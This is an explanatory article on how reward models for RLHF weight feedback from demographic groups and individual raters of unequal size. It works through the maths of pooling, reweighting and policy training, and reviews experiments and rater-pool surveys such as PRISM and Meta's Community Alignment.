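# Weighting feedback from demographic groups of unequal size when training reward models

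## What is a reward model, and what is a group's weight in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these judgements, use them to build a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The people who judge the answers may differ from the people who will use the language model. They may come mostly from one country or age group, or they may be a few dozen contractors. A group that supplies few of the judgements has little influence on the scores, and researchers have proposed several ways of weighting the judgements to change that.

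### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF process in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Current systems also go through other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Developers use RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where there is no answer key and it therefore matters whose preferences count.

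Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Their reward model was a language model with the final layer replaced so that it produced a single number instead of text.

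Raters supply picks and not numbers, so the training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer A, inverting the formula gives a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds.

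Training looks for the scores that make the observed picks least surprising. For each comparison the developer computes a log-loss, $-\ln \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. The loss is about 0.11 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The developer averages this over all $n$ comparisons,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_k) - r(\text{rejected}_k)\big),$$

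and adjusts the reward model until the average is as small as it will go. Every comparison enters with the same factor, $1/n$. A weighting scheme replaces that factor with something else.

This loss does not depend on who made the comparison, so when raters disagree about a pair of answers, the best fit is a compromise. Suppose a fraction $p$ chose A and the score gap is $d$. The average loss on that pair is $-p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln(1-\sigma(d))$. Its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = p$. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit that pair freely, its best fit therefore predicts exactly the share of raters who chose A. Real reward models share their parameters across all prompts and only come close. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) criticizes the standard method for dropping the index that identifies the rater and thus fitting an average rater who may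 match nobody.

How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. A common assumption, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states explicitly, is that each pair of answers has one stable probability that a particular answer will be picked, and that each pick is a noisy sample of it. More picks then bring the estimate closer to the true probability. But if two groups want different things, more picks only give a more precise estimate of the mix of their preferences, and that mix depends on who was asked.

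*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether annotators' picks are preferences at all, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing an annotator gives them a weight of zero, so a developer who cleans the data is already reweighting it.

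### From scores to a policy

The policy is the AI model that writes the answers. In the last step it produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard can end up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which gives the objective

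$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer generated by the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

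The objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers, this means that training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the score gap. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times likelier relative to B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same gap multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A modest lean in the scores can thus become a near-certainty in the answers, which is how the mix of raters reaches the user.

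Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a log-loss of the same form. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method. The same weighting question arises in DPO. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) write the DPO loss as a weighted sum over groups.

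### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants a model to represent the adults of a country where 30% of adults live in the countryside, but rural raters made only 10% of the comparisons the developer collected. The rural population share is 30%, and the rural rating share is 10%. The rural group weight is the fraction of the training objective that rural raters' judgements make up, and it depends on how the developer uses the comparisons in training.

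If the developer pools everything, the rural group weight is 10%, the same as the rating share. If the developer multiplies the loss on each rural comparison by some factor, the group weight rises, to 30% or to any other figure, while the rating share stays at 10% because nobody has collected anything new. (Choosing the factor so that group weight matches population share is a standard problem in survey statistics.) In symbols, with $L_g$ for the average loss on group $g$'s comparisons and $w_g$ for its group weight,

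$$L = \sum_g w_g L_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1,$$

and pooled training is the case in which $w_g$ equals the rating share.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that, under such a loss, the best-fitting single reward model predicts the weighted average of the groups' own preference probabilities for each pair of answers. They define a group's weight through the chance that it is the one to give feedback on a given pair, so the weight can differ greatly between prompts and from the group's share of the whole dataset. Rural raters with 10% of all comparisons might supply half of those about farming and none of those about city transport. Their weight on the transport prompts is then zero, and multiplying their other comparisons does not directly raise it.

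A group's population share depends on the target population, which could be the model's present users, the citizens of one country, or everyone alive. The same group of raters can be too large by one standard and too small by another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim that it captured broader human values.

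### Raters who answer more often

Individual raters can also have unequal influence. A rater who makes 50 comparisons contributes 50 terms to the average loss, and so has 50 times the influence of a rater who makes one. If 99 people make one comparison each and one person makes 50, that person accounts for 50 of the 149 comparisons, or about 34% of the training objective.

Real datasets have been at least this lopsided. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of their data. The researchers gave every comparison equal weight. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that used a web browser, five of 56 contractors provided around half of the data, which included written demonstrations as well as comparisons. That averages about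 10% for each of the five and 1% for each of the rest.

The remedy is to divide each rater's loss by the number of comparisons that rater made. With $R$ raters, $N_i$ comparisons from rater $i$, and $\ell_{ik}$ for the log-loss on the $k$-th of them, the objective becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ik}.$$

The person with 50 comparisons now has 1% of the weight in the objective, as does each of the other 99 people. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes weighting raters as though a lottery had picked them for a citizens' panel. It uses this division and describes it as "one person, one voice". Dividing the weight this way has the same effect as drawing a rater at random and then drawing one of that rater's comparisons at random.

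The proposal is right to keep this step separate from the weights that make the raters representative, because the division gives each rater equal total weight but doesn't correct for who took part. Suppose 10 of 100 raters belong to a group, and each of them makes five comparisons while everyone else makes one. The group's rating share is 50 out of 140, or about 36%. After the division, its group weight is 10%, the same as its share of the raters. If the group makes up 30% of the target population, the division has moved its weight from slightly too high to far too low.

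There is a case for letting raters who make more comparisons have more influence. If every rater has the same total weight, one hasty click from someone who made a single comparison counts as much as 50 comparisons from someone else, which makes the scores noisier. The Anthropic researchers also checked the writing of their busiest workers and kept working with those they judged good, so the number of comparisons a rater made was partly related to quality in their data. But that number also depends on who has spare time and needs the pay, and neither seems a good reason to give someone more influence over questions of value.

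A common correction in reward model training gives prompts equal weight, but not the people who rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss on each prompt by its number of pairs. They did this to stop the reward model from overfitting, and Lambert explains that it also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating. A contractor who ranked 500 prompts still counted 500 times as much as one who ranked a single prompt.

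Dividing by rater also requires a record of who made each comparison. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets open to researchers typically hold a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. But PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, gives each rater a stable identifier, and Raj chose it for that reason. Anyone outside the developer needs such identifiers to compute a per-rater weight. Computing a group's rating share requires some record of where raters come from.

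### A worked example: North and South

An invented example will help compare the different weighting rules. A developer asks 1,000 people to compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. 900 of them belong to a group called North and 100 to a group called South. Each person makes one comparison, so weighting raters equally gives the same result as weighting comparisons equally. In North, 70% of people prefer A, compared with 10% in South.

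| Group | Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 630 | 270 |
| South | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 1,000 | 640 | 360 |

Unless stated otherwise, the target population has the same group proportions as the raters, so South's population share and rating share are both 10%. Pooled training also gives South a group weight of 10%. The pooled preference for A is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64$, and the best-fitting reward model scores A above B by $\ln(0.64/0.36)$, or about 0.58.

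## What happens to a small group when all ratings are pooled?

When all ratings are pooled, a small group loses influence in both reward model training and policy training. The reward model fits an average in which the group counts for little, and policy training then makes the policy almost always choose the response that average favours, even when it is favoured only modestly. Developers may also have removed some of the group's judgements before either step, by taking majority votes or by discarding comparisons on which raters disagree.

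### The reward model fits an average

In the North and South example, the pooled reward model predicts that 64% of people prefer A. That is 6 points away from North's 70% and 54 points away from South's 10%. Write $\eta$ for South's rating share, and $p_N$ and $p_S$ for the shares of North and South that prefer A. The pooled prediction is $(1-\eta)p_N + \eta p_S$, so its distance from South's own preference is

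$$(1-\eta)\,|p_N - p_S| = 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54.$$

For North the same calculation gives $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Each group's error is the disagreement between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the ratings. A reward model trained on South alone would score A 2.20 below B, whereas the pooled model scores A 0.58 above B.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of groups. They assume a linear reward model, which multiplies a list of features of the answer by a list of parameters and adds up the results. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters that pooled training arrives at, and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that would fit group $u$ alone. Then

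$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},$$

where $\eta(u)$ is the group's rating share and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the feature list. The remaining term, $\epsilon$, depends on how unusual the group is. Pick some other group as a reference point: $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ lies from it than any other group does. For two answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between their percentages. In the example $\epsilon$ is 0.6, so the bound is $0.135/D$ for South and $0.015/D$ for North.

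The proof first shows that a small change in the parameters has a limited effect on the predictions, so badly wrong predictions imply badly wrong parameters. It then shows that the pooled average must lie at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ away from the unusual group's preferences. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the gap is not a result of small samples.

However, the proof covers only the group whose preferences are most distant from the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues call this group the minority, but define it by distance, not size. For a group with middling views, $\epsilon$ can be negative, which makes the bound uninformative. Suppose the example also included a few raters from a third group, 64% of whom preferred A. The pooled reward model would fit them perfectly, however few they were. Pooling hurts a small group only where it disagrees with the others. Shrinking an already small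 group also changes little, since cutting its share of ratings from 10% to 1% raises $1-\eta(u)$ only from 0.90 to 0.99.

A second theorem extends the bound to the policy, where the group's loss grows with $1/\beta^2$. Its proof appears to contain a slip, because it squares the distance between the parameters without squaring $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. That quantity is below one, so squaring it weakens the bound but leaves it positive. Both bounds are minimum values under idealised assumptions, and they don't predict how much worse the answers will be for real users.

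### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

With three or more answers, a single score for each answer cannot always reproduce the preferences on every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's pick but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's group. They prove that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that people prefer an answer to one of the alternatives. The result requires unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores so that there is one best fit. Real training only approximates these conditions.

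With two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule and A wins, but adding a third answer can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds C, a clumsy version of B, and everyone prefers B to C. The 640 people who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, and the 360 who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. A then wins an average of $(64+64)/2 = 64\%$ of its comparisons, and B wins $(36+100)/2 = 68\%$. The reward model now scores B highest, although 64% of people still prefer A to B. A group's influence therefore depends partly on which answers the developer includes. It also depends on whether raters answer honestly, because the 640 could put A back on top by claiming to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport.

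Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college. To use invented numbers, suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by twenty units each. The average user gains 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out.

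Ranking by Borda count and ranking by average benefit agree if the variation between raters follows the same pattern for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer who wants to give South more weight because it cares more about the outcome would need other evidence that it does. The researchers warn against taking this too far, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

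They also found this kind of compromise in real data that combined two sets of annotator instructions instead of two demographic groups. In Anthropic's public dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the pooled model.

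### Policy training widens the lead

A reward model that predicts 64% for A still partly reflects the people who prefer B, but policy training can remove most of their influence. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, if a share $p$ of raters prefer A, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$.

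If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy gives A 64% of the time, in line with the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 0.64 to 0.36 are raised to the tenth power, becoming about 315 to 1, so the policy gives A about 99.7% of the time. Here, a group's approval means the share of its members who prefer the given answer to the alternative, averaged over the policy's answers.

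| Policy | Gives A | North's approval | South's approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 64% | 55.6% | 38.8% | 53.9% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.7% | 69.9% | 10.3% | 63.9% |

Overall approval is highest in the last row, so a developer who wants to please as many people as possible has a reason to prefer it. But it leaves South, and the 30% of North who also wanted B, worse off.

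Slocum and colleagues say $\beta$ usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes about 98–2. These figures are for a policy that has reached the exact optimum, and developers often stop training earlier, which reduces the effect.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They trace it to the starting model. If that model gives A 90% of the time, the policy gives it 94% of the time even with $\beta = 1$. If the starting model never gives B, no finite reward will make the policy do so. They sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model usually made one answer vastly more likely than the other. The reward models' preferences were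 much less lopsided. Length differences may be part of the reason, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word added.

The even start in the example may therefore be generous to South. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related point that the starting model can itself overfit to majority behaviour. But at small values of $\beta$, the exponent matters more than the start. A model that began by giving A only 10% of the time would still give it 97% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.1$. Raising $\beta$ well above 1 doesn't help either, because the policy then mostly stays where it started.

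Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which they call preference matching. It drops the starting model from the objective and rewards variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \ln \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The best policy then gives each answer exactly as often as the reward model's scores imply, so A appears 64% of the time regardless of the starting model. In practice, the plain version made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text, because almost all possible strings of words are nonsense and the new objective doesn't rule them out. The researchers then applied the new penalty only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability.

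This version reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long and somewhat less fluent. These divergence figures measure agreement with the reward model, not with any group of people. If the reward model has already averaged out South's preferences, a policy that matches it perfectly still gets 38.8% approval from South.

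Slocum and colleagues later tested a related method on another small model, Mistral-7B. They split the usual penalty into two parts so that a developer can increase variety without changing the pull towards the starting model. One setting reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. The method gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the common approach of making word choice more random. It worked best at a compromise between standard training and full proportionality, and quality fell as the policy moved closer to matching the raters. The gains were in variety, mathematics and calibration, so it is unclear whether any demographic group would notice an improvement.

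Another approach trains directly on the pairwise preferences, without scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, can keep several answers in use when no single answer beats all the others by majority. Under the paper's assumptions about how people rank answers, such a winner is rare. But in the running example A does beat all the others, so this method would always choose A and South would never get the answer it prefers.

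### Experiments with unequal groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how a reward model's accuracy changes as one group outnumbers another. They simulated the raters by instructing GPT-4 to choose either answers that an elementary school student could easily understand or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two groups' choices and measured how often each model predicted each group's choices. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

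| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.42 over the whole range, and most of the drop had occurred by the time the ratio reached 2:1. Majority accuracy rose by only about 0.05. A minority accuracy of 0.42 is worse than chance, which is plausible when two groups want opposite things. The most worrying result for a developer is in the last column, where overall accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. Someone who checked only that figure, on test data with the same mix of raters, would see no sign of a problem.

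The researchers also trained policies on these reward models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. For the group that wanted PhD-level answers, the trained policy won 52.0% of comparisons at a ratio of 1:1 and 45.1% at 10:1. A win rate below 50% suggests that this group would have been better off without the training. The test used only 50 prompts, so this seven-point drop alone could easily be chance. But two other pairs of simulated groups showed drops of about eight points for the smaller group, which makes chance less likely.

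An earlier experiment in the same paper used film reviews and had no direct conflict between the groups. In the preference data, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The majority didn't care about length, so short positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. Pooled training with GPT-2 produced long, positive reviews. Training for the worst-served group, the remedy the paper proposes, produced short, positive ones.

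A more recent experiment offers weaker support than its headline suggests. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group's picks 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group's 40.3%, a gap of 15.9 points. The researchers then sorted the raters into clusters and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. The gap fell to 9.6 points, and overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%.

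The pooled model scored 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two outcomes. The researchers held back a quarter of the raters for testing, which implies roughly 240 test comparisons, and with so few the result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The pooled model seems to have learned almost nothing useful about anyone, rather than serving a majority at a minority's expense. Gopinadh and colleagues label one group the majority and two the minorities, but they assigned 20 raters to each, so the simulation had no majority. The rise of 21 points is good evidence that separate reward models help when groups want incompatible things. The gap between groups is weak evidence about the effect of group size, and its fall of 6.3 points is small for a test of this size. The researchers did not train a policy.

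### Majority votes and filtered comparisons

Some developers ask several people to judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. If all 1,000 people in the example voted, the dataset would contain one label, "A is better", and no sign that 360 people disagreed. The effect is milder with small panels. If each panel had five people drawn at random, A would win on about 75% of panels, compared with 64% of individual picks. South would hold a majority on fewer than one panel in a hundred. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) criticizes both voting and averaging for treating disagreement as noise. It adds that the losses can accumulate, since a person may be in the minority on formality, length and style at once.

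Discarding disputed comparisons has a less obvious bias. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which at least 80% of raters agree. This removes the A–B pair, and with it the evidence that the groups differ. But if 90% of North prefers one answer in another pair and 90% of South prefers the other, overall agreement is 82%. That pair stays in because South is too small to bring agreement below 80%, and the reward model learns North's preference.

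Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, studied a softer form of filtering for image generators. They divide minority labels into errors, such as those made by careless raters, and genuine but unusual tastes. Their method compares each label with the predictions of several versions of the model saved during training. A label gets less weight if those predictions tend to differ from it and fluctuate between versions. This reduces the influence of genuine tastes as well as errors. In one example, they asked 25 people to choose between two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left picture and seven preferred the right, which the original dataset labelled the winner. That label could well reflect an honest preference, since seven of the 25 people shared it.

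There is a good case for filtering labels that really are errors. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in their training data at random, the model's average score on ImageReward, an automated measure of image quality, fell from 0.16 to 0.00, losing about half of the gain from training on preferences. Slocum and colleagues similarly concede that, if disagreement is random error, favouring the majority in policy training cleans up the data much as a vote would. They note that raters in the Anthropic data disagreed about 37% of the time, and that much of this disagreement may be noise.

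But random flips are errors by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer removes real dissent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently. An 80–20 split can occur because everyone agrees about a pair but 20% of the picks are slips, or because a fifth of the raters belong to a group that sincerely disagrees. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to know who made each pick and preferably to ask some people twice. Slips should be scattered across raters and mostly disappear the second time, while a group's dissent should recur among the same people.

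## Who gives the feedback, and how far do groups disagree?

Developers of reward models rarely disclose who supplied the judgements. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that developers choose these people and often don't document the choice. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* describes detailed demographic records as rare in public preference datasets. Much of what outsiders know comes from a few early studies in which researchers surveyed their own raters.

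### Early rater pools

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares five of these surveys with its own dataset. They cover Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, InstructGPT, DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, an Anthropic red-teaming study in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and an OpenAI project on summarising text.

| Project | Raters who answered | White | Asian | No university degree |
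|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assistant | 28 | 67.9% | 10.7% | 17.9% |
| InstructGPT | 19 | 31.6% | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Sparrow | 533 | 81.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 115 | 81.7% | 2.6% | 34.8% |
| OpenAI summarisation | 21 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 64.6% | 6.3% | 40.8% |

Graduates are the majority in every pool. Older people are scarce in the smallest pools. Nobody who answered the survey for Anthropic's assistant was 55 or over, and only one of the 19 InstructGPT respondents was. The ethnic mix varies so much between pools that a correction designed for one could make another worse.

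These surveys got too few responses to establish any group's share of the ratings. Only 19 of InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors and 115 of the 324 people in the red-teaming study answered. The surveys also count people, not comparisons, so they don't show how much of the data came from the one older InstructGPT respondent.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM so that researchers could link each rating to a person. They recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through the online research platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first described themselves and their values in a survey, then held up to six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from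 "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

The researchers aimed for samples of 300 people in the United States and 300 in Britain that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas meant to represent each region similarly. The pool of workers on Prolific limited how well they could meet these targets. Participants came from 75 countries of birth, but 22.5% were from the US, 20.9% from the rest of Europe and 19.5% from the UK. Only 7.9% were from Africa and 4.0% from Asia. About 99% of the text is in English. A developer whose target population was the whole world would have 60 people to represent Asia, where more than half of the world's people live.

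*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset from Meta called Community Alignment. The February 2026 version has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in a language other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in Anthropic's public dataset. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how different people rate the same answers. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups' ratings may differ only because the groups asked about different things.

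Meta wanted its raters to mirror each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gave the recruiting firm target figures. The pool missed those targets by a wide margin. Meta then recruited a second wave from the underrepresented groups and used an algorithm to select a balanced subset in each country. The subsets total 2,215 people, or 61% of all raters. They match the targets on age, gender and ethnicity to within 10%, but Meta did not balance them on education. The firm paid between $28 and $90 an hour. If Meta missed its targets at those rates, smaller developers probably will too, and they will have to correct the mix afterwards.

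Weighting cannot correct some gaps in who gives feedback. Meta's task instructions were in English and the firm screened for some knowledge of it, so an Indian who speaks only Hindi could not take part. Weighting the Hindi comparisons ten times as heavily would still count only Hindi speakers who also know some English.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. Developers usually generate these independently, from one model or several. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, an average of only 15% of the sets across 21 models contained an answer that reflected traditional values. They then asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, and the figure rose to 60%.

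The difference also affected training. The researchers used DPO to train a small Llama model towards traditional values, using PRISM's prompts and an AI judge that picked the more traditional answer in each pair. The trained model beat its pre-DPO version 56% of the time when trained on PRISM's original answers, and 81% of the time when trained on the deliberately varied ones. Raising South's group weight cannot recover its preferred answer if that answer never appears among the candidates.

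### When does a change of weight matter?

Write $w$ for South's group weight and $P$ for the pooled preference for A, so that $P = (1-w)p_N + w\,p_S$. If a developer changes South's weight from $w$ to $w'$, the pooled preference changes by

$$P' - P = (w' - w)(p_S - p_N).$$

In the running example, giving the two groups equal weight raises South's weight from 10% to 50%. The pooled preference for A changes by $0.4 \times (0.1 - 0.7) = -0.24$, falling from 64% to 40%, and B becomes the favourite. If the groups' preferences for A had differed by only 5 points, the same change of weight would have moved the pooled preference by 2 points. With more than two groups, the shift is at most the total weight moved multiplied by the gap between the two most distant groups.

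A two-point shift can still matter when the pooled preference is close to 50%. Suppose 52% of North and 47% of South prefer A. Weighting the groups equally moves the pooled preference for A from 51.5% to 49.5%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting policy that gives A half the time, the trained policy would give A about 45% of the time instead of about 65%. If the groups' preferences were 70% and 65% instead, the policy would give A more than 99.9% of the time under either weighting.

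A developer therefore needs to know how much the groups disagree on particular kinds of question, and which of those questions are nearly tied.

### Measured differences between groups

Li and colleagues used PRISM to test nine public reward models. For each pair of answers that a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the participant did. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs on which the orders match. For each of nine personal attributes, they subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest group's. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

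| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, those by location for eight, and those by gender for four. But chance could account for a good part of the gap by religion, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups and shrink with their size, and religion has many small groups. PRISM includes four Sikhs and six followers of folk religions. Four participants supply roughly 200 pairs in total, which leaves a margin of error of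 about seven points either way, and more if each person's ratings resemble one another. The figures for age are more reliable because every age band has over 100 people, and the gap by age never exceeds 5.4 points.

A developer also cannot put these gaps in agreement into the formula for the weight shift, which needs differences in preference. A reward model could match 60% of North's picks and 60% of South's but miss on different pairs for each group, so that the groups disagree with each other on those pairs. The gap in agreement would be zero, but changing the weights could still alter many answers. A gap can also appear without a difference in preference if one group's members rated less consistently or chose harder subjects.

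Li and colleagues also compared what participants said they wanted from a model before they had used one. Groups differed most by religion, location and ethnicity, and the differences were clearest in how much participants cared about values, creativity, safety and diversity. In another test, they had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group. Reward models gave its non-religious answers higher average scores than its answers as a member of any religious group. This is evidence about how reward models treat GPT-4o's imitations of Muslims or Buddhists, but only weak evidence about how they treat answers from real ones.

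Kirk and colleagues compared which models participants from different regions preferred in the PRISM dataset. Relative to the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven among those from Africa. These shifts are large, but the researchers found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, and PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa.

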